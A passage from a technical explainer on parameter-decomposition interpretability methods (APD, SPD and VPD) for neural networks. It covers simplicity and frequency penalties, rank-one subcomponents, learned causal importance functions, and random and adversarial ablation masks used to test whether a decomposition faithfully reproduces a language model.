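APD's simplicity penalty raises a different problem. The one-layer version has one matrix that reads and one that writes, each of rank one, so its total rank is two. The two-layer version has four such matrices, so its total rank is four. With 1,024 components and 8 bits per strength, as in the earlier calculation, describing the mechanism on one input takes 26 bits for the one-layer version and 42 for the two-layer version.

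Adding neurons within a layer doesn't increase this count. If 50 neurons in one layer all take x as input, their weights form a single column, which has rank one. Only adding layers increases the count, even when the network computes the same function.

Braun and colleagues want to measure the algorithm that a network has learned, regardless of its architecture. But they acknowledge that layers remain "slightly privileged", because rank is defined only when the parameters are divided into matrices. They still expect APD to find components that span many layers, though perhaps with more difficulty.

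The penalty doesn't directly encourage APD to cut a mechanism at the layer boundary. Splitting the two-layer mechanism into one component per layer would take 52 bits, ten more than keeping it whole, because the second component needs its own index. A more likely failure is that APD moves the work into one layer. The weights of the example allow this:

| | Layer 1 reads | Layer 1 writes | Layer 2 reads | Layer 2 writes |
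|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Component B | 0 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.25 |

The sum matches the target model. At x = 1 the attributions are 2.0 for A and 0.3 for B, so if APD keeps one component, it keeps A. A alone computes x + ReLU(x) exactly, using only layer 1. With the exponent of 0.9 that Braun and colleagues used on their two-layer network, A's simplicity penalty is 2, while the true two-layer mechanism's is 1 + 0.63 + 1 + 0.29 = 2.92. So if APD matches only weights and outputs, the false decomposition has a lower loss than the true one.

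Removing B doesn't reveal the mistake either, because removing all of it leaves the output at 2.0 and removing part of it changes the output by less than 0.09. The failure resembles the shortcut of cross-layer transcoders, which can compute early what the model computes in a later layer. But the example shows only that APD's loss permits the error, and training might not produce it.

There is some experimental evidence of the same problem, though it is weak. Braun and colleagues built a two-layer network by hand to compute four separate functions. Each function typically used neurons from both layers. APD mostly recovered one function per component, but for two of the components, the write weights in one layer ended up in other components. Braun and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have penalized weights too heavily when they were alone in a layer, or that hand-built networks may be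 harder to decompose. The run was also the best of many. APD made more errors on the trained two-layer network than on the one-layer network, but neither experiment isolates the effect of the penalty.

### A measure that ignores layers

As a replacement for rank, Braun and colleagues tentatively propose some variant of the *local learning coefficient*. This quantity comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. Consider all the weight settings near the trained one whose error is below some small tolerance $\epsilon$. Their volume shrinks as the tolerance does, roughly as

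$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda},$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the coefficient. It is small when one can change the weights in many ways without affecting the function.

In the worked example this measure behaves as Braun and colleagues would want. Call the read and write weights $r$ and $w$. For positive inputs, the one-layer network depends only on the product $rw$, and the two-layer network depends only on

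$$r_1w_1 + r_2w_2 + r_1w_1r_2w_2.$$

In both networks, one combination of the weights has to stay close to 1 and the others can vary freely. The mean squared error grows with the square of the deviation from 1, so the volume shrinks as $\epsilon^{1/2}$. The coefficient is therefore ½ for both networks, although their total ranks are two and four.

That calculation is still far from a usable penalty. It covers a whole network with a known function, whereas APD would need a value for each component. This would require defining which behaviour each component should preserve. The value would also have to be fast enough to compute throughout training.

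The later methods have not solved the problem. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* replaced APD's penalty with one that increases with each piece an input needs, where each piece lies in a single matrix. The penalty in the example is again two for one layer and four for two layers, and the paper lists favoring single layers as an issue for both methods. In April 2026, fifteen months after the APD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote that they had no principled, general-purpose measure of a piece's simplicity and called developing one an open problem.

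### The hidden-activation dilemma

The false decomposition above produces the right output, but its stream after layer 1 is 2.0 instead of 1.6. The hidden-activation loss that APD sometimes uses would penalise this difference. Braun and colleagues applied this loss just after each ReLU in the networks with one and two MLPs. They add that it can help on deeper models because it lets APD learn to match the target one layer at a time.

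Matching every hidden activation would be too strict, however, because idle mechanisms add noise. Suppose 100 idle mechanisms each add 0.01 or −0.01 at random to a neuron's input. Their sum is typically about 0.1 in size. If the neuron has a threshold of 0.3, it outputs zero, so the noise has no further effect.

A good decomposition drops all 100 mechanisms, which changes the neuron's input from about 0.1 to zero. A loss that compared inputs would count this change as an error, which APD could avoid only by treating the idle mechanisms as needed. Comparing activations after the ReLU avoids this error because the neuron outputs zero in both cases. But if the neuron is already on, the 0.1 passes through the ReLU into the residual stream, where later layers read it.

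A mechanism with parts in two layers also reads the stream twice, and other mechanisms may write to the stream between those reads. In the worked example, a leak of 0.1 into the stream after layer 1 raises layer 2's contribution from 0.4 to 0.425. Removing the source of the leak then appears to change the mechanism's layer 2 part but not its layer 1 part.

The noise stays small because positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If 50 of the 100 idle mechanisms contribute 0.01 each and someone removes only the other 50, the sum rises to 0.5. The neuron crosses its threshold and sends the next layer a signal that the target model never produced. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical case of this kind and argue that requiring the output to stay the same under the worst possible choice of removals would rule out decompositions that they would intuitively accept.

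How much to match is therefore still an open problem. Comparing activations after the nonlinearity is a reasonable compromise, but the argument for it relies on theories of how networks compute in superposition, which trained networks may not follow closely.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured a mean squared error of 0.41 in the hidden activations of the four-layer language model when they removed random amounts of the unneeded pieces. The error rose to 0.85 when they instead kept each piece only in proportion to its predicted importance, which removes more. The model's excess prediction loss, compared with the intact model, also roughly doubled, from 0.13 to 0.28. The loss should not have risen like this if the extra error were only harmless noise from idle mechanisms that later layers filtered out. So at least some of the increase in error probably reflects real errors in the decomposition,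 though we can't tell from the averages how much.

### Whole-network components or single-matrix pieces

Each APD component covers the whole network, so it includes the links between layers but takes a lot of memory. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed up to 38,912 pieces in their decomposition of the four-layer language model. That many whole-network components would contain about 1.1 trillion numbers.

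Their pieces are much smaller, because each is a rank-one part of a single matrix. Storing a piece takes 1,536 numbers for an attention matrix and 3,840 for an MLP matrix, and all 38,912 pieces together take about 121 million numbers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, which introduced this approach, shares Braun and colleagues' expectation that most mechanisms have low rank and occupy only a few layers. Storing the pieces as rank-one parts of single matrices doesn't test that expectation.

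The drawback is that the worked example becomes four separate pieces, with no record that they implement one function. A later step has to group them, for instance by checking which pieces the network's output depends on for the same inputs. Even a correct grouping doesn't show whether layer 2 uses layer 1's output or the two layers contribute independently.

Small pieces do make some errors easier to detect. In the false decomposition, component B contains a correction of −0.4 in layer 1 and a contribution in layer 2 that compensates for it. Removing B as a unit leaves the output at 2.0. If the two parts are separate pieces, removing only the correction raises the output to 2.5, and removing only the layer 2 part lowers it to 1.6, so either test shows that the pieces affect the output.

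The same strictness can count against a genuine mechanism. Suppose that on some input the two layers of one mechanism write 5 and −5, each reading the same original signal. If the mechanism is a single component, removing it leaves the output unchanged, so the network does not need it on that input. If it is split into two pieces, removing either one alone shifts the output by 5, so both count as needed. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that grouping pieces only after training makes their test stricter than necessary, but say it is unclear whether this matters much in practice. They suggest that future methods could group the pieces during training and then remove each group as a unit.

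*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* mentions an intermediate option where each piece has rank one but spans every matrix in the network. In the four-layer model, such a piece would contain 55,296 numbers, about 1/500 as many as a whole-network component. It would keep together the parts of a mechanism that reads and writes a single direction in each matrix, but the pieces of a higher-rank mechanism would still need to be grouped.

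## Splitting weight matrices into rank-one pieces and predicting which are needed

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* calls a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix a *subcomponent*. Each subcomponent consists of two vectors, $V$ and $U$, and a matrix $W^l$ is approximately the sum of its $C$ subcomponents:

$$W^l \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c^l\,(V_c^l)^\top.$$

The outer product $UV^\top$ is the matrix with entry $U_iV_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. Given activations $a$, a subcomponent computes the number $V^\top a$ and outputs $U$ multiplied by that number, so it reads from the direction $V$ and writes to the direction $U$. Doubling $U$ and halving $V$ leaves the matrix unchanged but halves $V^\top a$, so Bushnaq and colleagues multiply $V^\top a$ by the length of $U$ when they compare how active different subcomponents are.

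### More pieces than the rank

A matrix of rank two is always a sum of two rank-one matrices, but SPD and VPD can use more than two, because a network in superposition may store more features than it has dimensions. The standard example is a toy network that Elhage and colleagues published in 2022 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers. It compresses five input features into two numbers and then tries to recover all five. If the features are usually on, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. If they are rarely on, it can store all five, and the columns of its matrix may then point to the corners of a regular pentagon:

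$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31 \\ 0 & 0.95 & 0.59 & -0.59 & -0.95 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The natural subcomponents are five matrices, each with one of the five columns of $W$ in place and zeros everywhere else. They add up to $W$, and when only the second feature is on, the network needs only the matrix with the second column.

Singular value decomposition (SVD), the standard factorisation into rank-one pieces, cannot produce this result. Its pieces must have mutually perpendicular output directions, and a plane has room for only two of those. One valid SVD of this $W$ splits it into its top row and its bottom row. The second feature then needs both pieces, because it contributes 0.31 to one stored number and 0.95 to the other. This split is also arbitrary, because both singular values are about 1.58 and any other pair of perpendicular directions would be equally valid.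 SVD depends only on the matrix, whereas SPD and VPD choose subcomponents by their effects on the network's output.

SPD can be run without knowing the right number of subcomponents in advance. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a short account by Goodfire, the company that released the method, describes a run on a network of this kind that started with 20 subcomponents. SPD used five of them, one for each feature, and shrank the rest to almost zero.

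Subcomponents also take little memory, since 384 of them contain as many numbers as one 768×768 matrix. In each layer of their language model, Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 512 subcomponents for each of the query and key matrices and 1,024 for each of the other two attention matrices. They allowed 3,072 and 3,584 for the two MLP matrices, at least four times the maximum rank of 768. Together, the subcomponents contain about 4.3 times as many numbers as the weights they decompose. The same number of APD components would contain about 9,000 times as many numbers as these subcomponents do.

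### The delta component

SPD penalises the difference between a matrix and the sum of its subcomponents, but some difference always remains. VPD puts this remainder into an extra part for each matrix, the *delta component*:

$$\Delta^l = W^l - \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c^l\,(V_c^l)^\top.$$

Including the delta components makes the decomposition parameter-faithful by definition, even if the subcomponents are all zero and the delta components hold the entire network. To prevent this, VPD treats the delta components as unneeded on every input, so training has to make the network work with any fraction of them removed. VPD also penalises the mean square of their entries. Bushnaq and colleagues added this penalty because their removal tests are imperfect and a delta component, which can have any rank, could hide a complicated computation.

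Some remainder is probably unavoidable, because a 768×768 query matrix can have rank 768, while 512 rank-one pieces can add up to a matrix of rank 512 at most. But the remainder was small. VPD first trained the subcomponents for 400 steps just to match the weights. By the end of the full run, the mean squared entry of the delta components was 0.0000024, so a typical entry was about 0.0015. Removing all the delta components while keeping every subcomponent raised the model's prediction loss only from 2.71 to 2.72.

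*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) instead uses the delta component to hold the parts of the network that it doesn't decompose. Its method looks only for the mechanisms that a network uses on a chosen set of target data. The delta component can hold the rest of the network because it stays fully on for all other data. The method also shrinks the weights of any subcomponent that isn't needed for any input in the batch, so that unused subcomponents don't hold parts of the network too.

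### Predicting which subcomponents the network needs

The *causal importance* of a subcomponent is a number $g$ from 0 to 1 that measures how much the network needs it on a given input. One should be able to remove any fraction of the subcomponent up to $1-g$ without changing the output, which means all of it if $g$ is 0, up to 70% if $g$ is 0.3, and none if $g$ is 1. During training, each subcomponent's mask takes a value between $g$ and 1, chosen at random or by an adversary. Measuring importance directly would require far too many runs of the network, so SPD and VPD train a *causal importance function* to predict it.

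SPD gives each subcomponent its own small network to predict whether that subcomponent is needed. The network takes the single number $V^\top a$ as input and passes it through one hidden layer, usually of 16 neurons. Outputs below 0 are then set to 0, and outputs above 1 are set to 1. With 16 neurons, each network has 49 parameters.

One number is often too little information to predict whether a subcomponent is needed. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU($a_1 - a_2$), and one subcomponent supplies $a_1$ while another supplies $-a_2$. If $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 0$, the neuron outputs 1, and removing the $a_1$ subcomponent would change this to 0. If $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 2$, the neuron outputs 0 with or without that subcomponent. The subcomponent's activation is 1 in both cases, so SPD has to give it the same importance, although it is needed only in the first. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*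 anticipated problems like this and suggested giving the function that predicts importance information from the whole network.

Text adds another difficulty because a subcomponent's importance at one token can depend on the other tokens. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". A subcomponent may read the same number at both occurrences of "bank", but the second probably matters more for predicting what follows "manager". Christensen and Smith added a small attention network, with one layer and one head, to take the other tokens into account, but this slows the method down.

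VPD replaces all the small networks with one transformer. For each token, it takes the inputs to all 24 matrices of the target model, rescales each to a standard size and joins them into one list of 27,648 numbers. Eight layers of width 2,048 process these lists, and an output layer returns 38,912 importances per token. The importance of a subcomponent in layer 1 can therefore depend on activations in layer 4. Attention runs in both directions, so importance can also depend on later text. This is useful because information stored at one token may matter only if a later token attends to it.

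The published dimensions imply that the transformer using this added information has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the target model. Even so, the transformer and the subcomponents together contain less than a thousandth of the numbers that APD would need for the same number of components.

Requiring the output to stay the same under every partial removal should prevent a predictor this large from working out the answer itself and passing it on through its choice of subcomponents. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, SPD should in theory work with any method of predicting importances. In practice, the protection depends on how thorough the removal tests are.

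*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) makes the importance function part of the definition of a mechanism. It describes each mechanism by three things: the direction it reads, the direction it writes and the function that determines when it takes part. The reconstructed output of a matrix for input $x$ is then

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{c=1}^{C} g_c\,(V_c^\top x)\,U_c.$$

Here $g_c$ can depend on the entire text, so a rank-one matrix may contribute at one token but not at another, even if it reads the same number at both.

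### Training the importances

Nobody knows the true importances, so the function has no correct answers to learn from. The reconstruction loss raises an importance when removing the subcomponent damages the output. By itself, though, this loss would be lowest if every importance were 1, since nothing would then ever be removed. SPD and VPD therefore add an *importance-minimality loss*. Averaged over the $T$ tokens in a batch, it is

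$$L_{\text{min}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{l,c} |g_{t,c}^l|^p.$$

The exponent $p$ determines how heavily the loss penalises small importances:

| Importance | Penalty at p = 2.0 | Penalty at p = 1.0 | Penalty at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

At $p = 0.4$ the loss approximates the number of active subcomponents, which is the quantity to minimise. But that number is hard to optimise from the start, and training is much easier at $p = 2$. VPD therefore lowers $p$ steadily from 2.0 to 0.4 over the run. In the 400,000-step run on the language model, $p$ passed 1 at step 250,000. Early on, many subcomponents can keep small importances with almost no penalty. Later, the penalty pushes hardest on these small importances, and the number of active subcomponents falls.

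An exponent of 2 would not work in a sparse autoencoder. If one feature with activation 1 split into two identical features with activation 0.5 each, the penalty would fall from 1 to 0.5, so training would reward pointless splitting. Splitting a subcomponent in two instead raises the penalty from 1 to 2, because the network still needs all of both halves and each therefore has importance 1.

The loss also acts on the importances, not the weights. APD's simplicity penalty shrank the weights, which conflicted with the requirement that components add up to the target model. If an importance drops slightly too low, say to 0.95, the mask can be anywhere from 0.95 to 1, and the subcomponent does not have to shrink.

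When clamping holds a value at 0, small changes to the unclamped value below 0 have no effect, so training gets no signal to raise it. SPD let the clamped value fall slightly below 0, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that the resulting slightly negative masks made training unstable. VPD keeps the value at 0 but still passes a weak training signal when the importance should rise. They report that this change largely eliminated a kind of false splitting that SPD had shown under a strong minimality penalty. The weight on the minimality loss still needs careful tuning, because reconstruction is poor if it is too high and too many subcomponents stay active if it is too low.

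### Why rank one is not simple enough

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* had no separate simplicity loss, on the grounds that rank-one pieces of single matrices were already simple. But unrelated circuits can share a rank-one piece, because two rank-one matrices that read from the same direction, or write to the same direction, have a sum that is also rank one.

Alex Gibson's ping-pong construction, described in *Block structured computation in superposition*, packs many small circuits into one network and runs exactly one of them at a time. Each layer contains several blocks of neurons, and each circuit has its own pair of blocks. The running circuit's data alternate between its two blocks from one layer to the next, while large negative biases keep all the other blocks at zero. Every pair of blocks has its own connecting weights, so eight blocks per layer are enough for 8 × 8 = 64 circuits.

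Bushnaq and colleagues consider a version with 64 rank-one circuits in layers of width 21. If each block is a single neuron, the weights between the blocks of one layer and those of the next form an 8×8 grid, with one weight per circuit. The eight circuits that start from the same neuron share a column. A column is a rank-one matrix, so VPD could make it a single subcomponent, which the network would need whenever any of the eight circuits ran. Seven of its eight weights would be irrelevant each time, because the biases silence the neurons they feed into.

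Splitting such a column does not lower the minimality loss. The network needs exactly one subcomponent per input whether there are 8 or 64, so the loss is 1 in both cases.

The construction is artificial, but Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of a similar problem in some of their decompositions. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the activations pointed strongly along $V$ and the other when they pointed strongly in the opposite direction.

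### Penalising frequent use

VPD's answer is a *frequency-minimality loss*, which makes each use of a subcomponent more expensive the more often the network needs it. Let $s_c^l$ be the sum of $|g_{t,c}^l|^p$ over all tokens in the batch, which is roughly the number of tokens on which the subcomponent is active. The loss is

$$L_{\text{freq}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{l,c} s_c^l \log_2(1 + s_c^l).$$

Suppose a batch of 6,400 tokens runs each of the 64 ping-pong circuits 100 times. With one subcomponent per column, each subcomponent is active on 800 tokens, and the loss is $\log_2 801$, or about 9.6. Splitting the columns into one subcomponent per circuit now lowers the loss to $\log_2 101$, or about 6.7, because each subcomponent is active on only 100 tokens. Splitting a mechanism that always works as a whole would still double its penalty, because both halves would be active on the same tokens.

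In the language-model run, the frequency loss had half the weight of the minimality loss, so the combined penalty for one full use of a subcomponent was proportional to $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+s)$. That is about 2.7 for a subcomponent active on 10 tokens of the batch and 7.6 for one active on 10,000. Bushnaq and colleagues found that giving the frequency loss too little weight tended to leave fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated roles.

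They chose the logarithm mainly by trial and error, but they also justify it using description length. Computers store the numbers in a subcomponent with limited precision, and each extra bit halves the rounding error. This error affects the output only when the network uses the subcomponent. If the damage on one token grows with the square of the rounding error, a subcomponent used 16 times as often must have a quarter of the error to do the same total damage, so it needs two more bits per number. The number of bits needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of uses. Multiplying this by the number of uses gives a term of the form $s \log_2 s$.

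The argument assumes that an error of a given size does about the same damage in every subcomponent and on every input where the network needs it. This is probably false for a real model, and the argument doesn't determine how much weight the loss should have. It does give a reason to penalize frequently used subcomponents more, but Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident their choice is the best one.

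The penalty can separate circuits only if the network uses them on different tokens. A commenter under *[Linkpost] Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a forum post announcing VPD, thought the method would struggle with a layer containing many circuits that are all in use on every token. The commenter expected this to be much easier to handle if the circuits were sometimes idle, unless they were always idle together.

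### What a single-matrix piece leaves out

A subcomponent may not be meaningful by itself. For example, a layer that copies a two-dimensional vector has rank two, so it needs at least two subcomponents. Any two perpendicular directions in the plane work equally well, so only the sum of the subcomponents describes what the layer does.

Mechanisms that span layers have a similar problem. No single subcomponent can be a cross-layer mechanism, and the losses don't determine which subcomponents should be combined into one. Suppose a subcomponent in layer 1 and another in layer 3 are each active on 100 tokens. The minimality and frequency losses are the same whether these are the same 100 tokens or two separate sets of 100, because each loss treats every subcomponent separately. VPD's importance function takes input from all the layers at once, but it outputs a separate number for each subcomponent,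 so the subcomponents have to be grouped by clustering after training.

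## Checking importance by random and adversarial ablation

The causal importance function predicts which subcomponents the network needs. To check these predictions, SPD and VPD repeatedly run the target model with some subcomponents partly removed and compare its output with the intact model's.

### From importance to mask

At each token, a subcomponent's mask depends on its importance $g$ and on a number $r$ between 0 and 1, which Bushnaq and colleagues call a source:

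$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r.$$

| Importance | Mask at r = 0 | Mask at r = 0.4 | Mask at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The delta component, which VPD always treats as unneeded, has its own $r$ as its mask. The masked matrix is then

$$W'(r) = \sum_{c} m_c\, U_c V_c^\top + r_\Delta\, \Delta.$$

Since every token has its own masks, a single forward pass uses slightly different weights at each token.

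A small increase in $g$ raises the mask by $1-r$ times that amount, so the reconstruction loss can correct an importance that is too low.

Bushnaq and colleagues report that training on a simpler loss, which uses the importances themselves as masks (setting every $r$ to 0), gives almost perfect reconstruction trivially, without capturing more of the target model's computation. In the earlier example of a layer that copies a two-dimensional vector, the inputs lie in three directions at 120° to each other. Instead of two subcomponents, a decomposition could have three that each copy one direction, and mark only the one that matches the input as needed. It could then add subcomponents that are never marked as needed to make the sum match the layer's weights.

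This spurious version gives the right output with one active subcomponent instead of two, so it has a lower minimality loss. It gives the wrong output when $r$ is nonzero. On the input (1, 0), the first subcomponent alone returns (1, 0), but also switching on the second changes the output to about (1.25, −0.43), which is too long and points in the wrong direction. Bushnaq and colleagues use this error to explain why masking should stop their method from splitting mechanisms in this way.

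### Random masks

SPD draws each $r$ at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Its main reconstruction loss averages over $S$ such draws:

$$L_{\text{stoch}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} D\big(f(x \mid W),\; f(x \mid W'(r^{(s)}))\big).$$

For language models, $D$ is again the KL divergence. One random draw per training step turned out to be enough, because each step makes a new one. VPD's 400,000-step run used 64 sequences of 512 tokens per step, so it sampled about 13 billion random sets of masks, one per token, which is still a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

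*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* describes this loss as somewhat noisy, because it multiplies every subcomponent in the network by a random number at once. SPD therefore adds a second loss, which masks one matrix at a time and leaves the others intact. Both losses measure the error at the network's final output. Adding the second loss should not change which decomposition is best, since leaving a matrix intact is equivalent to setting $r$ to 1 for all its subcomponents, as long as they sum to the original matrix.

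Masking one matrix at a time would not be enough, especially for mechanisms that span layers. In the earlier example of self-repair, where layer 2 makes up any shortfall from layer 1, each layer would appear unneeded when masked alone. When both are masked at random, the output is $m_1 + m_2(1-m_1)$, which averages 0.75 instead of 1, and this error increases the loss.

The one-at-a-time loss also takes a lot of compute, because it needs a separate forward pass for every matrix, or 24 passes for the four-layer language model. VPD replaces both losses with one that needs a single pass. For each token, it picks a random number from 1 to 24, chooses that many matrices at random and masks only those. About 4% of tokens have one masked matrix, and another 4% have all 24. The rest have between 2 and 23, for example a query matrix in the first layer and an MLP matrix in the last. VPD can mask any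 of about 16.8 million sets of matrices, compared with only 25 for SPD's two losses.

In many toy networks, random masks are enough to find a good decomposition. When Bushnaq and colleagues tried random masks on language models, they ran into several problems and concluded that they had underestimated the importance of the worst masks.

### What the average hides

If a decomposition marks two parts as unneeded, and they add 1 and −1 to an output, then applying masks $m_A$ and $m_B$ to them gives a squared error of $(m_A - m_B)^2$. The average error over random masks is 1/6, but the maximum is 1, which occurs when one mask is 1 and the other is 0.

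The gap can be much larger with many parts. With 100 pairs that add 0.1 and −0.1, the average squared error under random masks is again 0.17, because the errors from different pairs mostly cancel. But removing the negative part of every pair shifts the output by 10, for a squared error of 100, which is a hundred times the worst case for the first decomposition.

This couldn't happen if the random loss were exactly zero, except at isolated masks that have no chance of being drawn, but in practice the loss is never zero. Training balances the average error against the penalty for marking subcomponents as needed, so it may well leave a small average error to keep 200 importances at 0.

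Random draws also leave most of the space of masks untested. With 10,000 unneeded subcomponents, the average $r$ falls between 0.49 and 0.51 on almost every draw, so random masks nearly always remove about half of the unneeded material and practically never remove almost all of it. Masking random subsets of matrices adds some variety, but each masked matrix still usually loses about half of its unneeded material.

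To test how much the adversarial loss matters, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the language model again with the same settings but without that loss. An adversarial search could then find permitted masks that made reconstruction worse than random. The adversarial loss improved the decomposition most at small values of $r$, where the masks remove most of what the method classifies as unneeded. This fits the arithmetic above, since random sampling almost never produces such masks.

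In the forum post announcing VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the problem casts some doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks inside a model, which often ablate at random with no adversary or just look for the largest set of parts they can remove together. The VPD paper makes a similar point about methods that learn a mask and use it directly as the ablation, since removing the masked weights only partly might change the output. The suspicion is reasonable, but it rests mainly on how those methods work. The control run shows that SPD-style training can leave bad combinations undetected, but it doesn't measure how often other methods do so.

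### Searching for the worst masks

VPD adds a loss that uses the most damaging masks it can find:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \max_{r}\; D\big(f(x \mid W),\; f(x \mid W'(r))\big).$$

The adversarial search uses gradient ascent to approximate the maximum error, since it can't find the true maximum. It computes how the error would change with each $r$, moves every $r$ in the direction that increases the error, and clamps any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1. Clamping keeps each mask between $g$ and 1, so the search can't remove anything the importance function has marked as fully needed. The search also controls the masks of the delta components.

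For the pair of parts that add 1 and −1, a search with a step size of 0.5 goes as follows:

| Step | r for the first part | r for the second part | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1.0 (clamped from 1.9) | 0.0 (clamped from −0.8) | 1.00 |

Training then adjusts the subcomponents and their importances to reduce the error at these masks. It can do this by marking both parts as important, or by changing them so that they no longer depend on each other.

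Each step of the search needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so restarting the search on every batch would be slow. During training, VPD keeps its sources from one batch to the next and updates them three times per training step. The third update uses the same pass as the main training step, so only the first two need extra passes. Each of the 64 sequences has separate sources at each of its 512 positions, for a total of about 1.3 billion numbers.

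The text at each position changes with every batch, but the sources carry over from one batch to the next. Their learning rate is 0.01, so a source typically needs dozens of training steps to move from 0 to 1. This makes it hard for the sources to adapt to a quirk of one text, so they tend to target weaknesses that recur across many texts.

VPD gives the random and adversarial losses equal weight. Bushnaq and colleagues keep the random loss mainly because it prevents training from stalling early. It also prevents the method from improving worst-case reconstruction by making ordinary reconstruction worse.

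They describe the persistent sources as efficient but not principled. Training might trap the search at a point where no small change increases the error, even though masks elsewhere would produce a much larger one. A low adversarial loss would then not show that the decomposition is robust to ablation. For evaluation, they therefore start a new search on every batch, run it for more steps than in training, and use one source per subcomponent for the whole batch.

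At the end of the main run, the divergence was 0.24 under random masks, 0.57 under the persistent adversarial masks and 0.93 under fresh ones. The first two were measured by masking random subsets of matrices, which may explain some of the gap from the third. Even so, a low training loss clearly does not establish robustness, and Bushnaq and colleagues treat the search for fresh adversarial masks as their most important measure of faithfulness.

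### Why complete robustness is too strict

An unrestricted search could exploit the noise from idle circuits in superposition. If 100 idle circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01, the search could keep only the 50 or so positive ones and raise the total to about 0.5, but this selection would work for only one input.

This is why the evaluation shares sources across the batch. On another input, the same 50 remaining circuits would have a different mixture of signs, and their sum would typically be only about 0.07. Masks tuned to the noise on one input therefore do little damage on others. Sharing sources doesn't protect two parts that cancel in the same way on every input, because one choice of masks separates them everywhere. Ideally, Bushnaq and colleagues would share the sources across the entire dataset, but this would take too much compute during training.

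They illustrate the difference with someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology by masking the subcomponents that matter only in biological text. The edited model should behave normally on all other text. The mask is not tuned to the noise on any unrelated text, so it is very unlikely to match that noise, and a chance match would affect only that text. A systematic flaw in the decomposition, however, could cause the edit to change the model's behaviour on many unrelated texts.

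They therefore judge how much robustness is enough by asking which removals people are likely to make when studying or editing the model, and on which inputs. If the decomposition is robust to those removals, failures elsewhere may not matter. They accept that idle circuits slightly affect the output, so a description that omits these circuits is only mostly faithful. But it is far shorter and still predicts the model's behaviour in almost every case of interest.

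This standard is easier to apply to editing than to explaining a whole model. Someone who makes one edit can test it directly, but explaining the whole model requires combining explanations of many separate inputs. Suppose the network needs subcomponents 1, 2 and 3 on one text, and 3 and 4 on another. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} explains both only if adding 4 leaves the first output unchanged and adding 1 and 2 leaves the second unchanged. Such combinations are a small part of what the adversarial search can try, but there are still far too many to test one by one. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't know how much robustness this kind of combination requires, or whether their decomposition has enough.

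They suggest directing the search towards combinations of this type, for example by switching on the subcomponents that matter for other inputs in the same batch. This would test the desired property more directly than searching over all masks. It might also make the search less likely to exploit noise, though it could miss flaws that appear only with partial masks.

### Where the decomposition breaks

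Bushnaq and colleagues tested the finished decomposition on a batch of 128 sequences of 512 tokens, with searches of increasing length:

| Steps in the adversarial search | KL divergence from the target model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that ignored its input and gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 20 steps, the masked model still generates text that makes some sense. By 160 steps, its divergence is far higher than uniform guessing would produce, which means that it gives almost no probability to tokens to which the target model gives high probability.

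The search can change only what the importance function allows, so these results show that removing supposedly unneeded subcomponents can destroy the model's output. The decomposition is therefore not mechanistically faithful by the strict definition. In an explainer on VPD, Goodfire lists the conditions that subcomponents should meet, including that they still behave like the original model, and says that if they meet these conditions, "we can be confident that we've found real, computational structure". The decomposition still behaves like the original model under random masks and short searches, but not under long searches.

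An ordinary edit might not cause similar damage, because a 320-step search adjusts tens of thousands of masks together solely to increase the error, and the low error under random masks suggests that such combinations are rare. The results also leave unclear how much of the damage comes from real flaws. Sharing sources across 128 sequences makes it harder to exploit noise, but with so many masks to adjust, a long search could still fit peculiarities of the batch. Applying the masks from one batch to new text would help test this. If the divergence stayed high, the flaw would be systematic, while a sharp fall would point to noise.

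Bushnaq and colleagues attribute only part of the breakdown to noise. They call the decomposition less robust than they would like and suspect that much greater robustness is possible. They also describe their search as relatively primitive, so a better one might find equally bad masks in fewer steps. The number of steps therefore measures robustness only against this particular search.

The step size matters too. As a rough rule, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate is kept close to 2, which gives a learning rate of 0.1 for 20 steps and 0.00625 for 320. A longer search can then tune the masks more precisely without moving them further in total.

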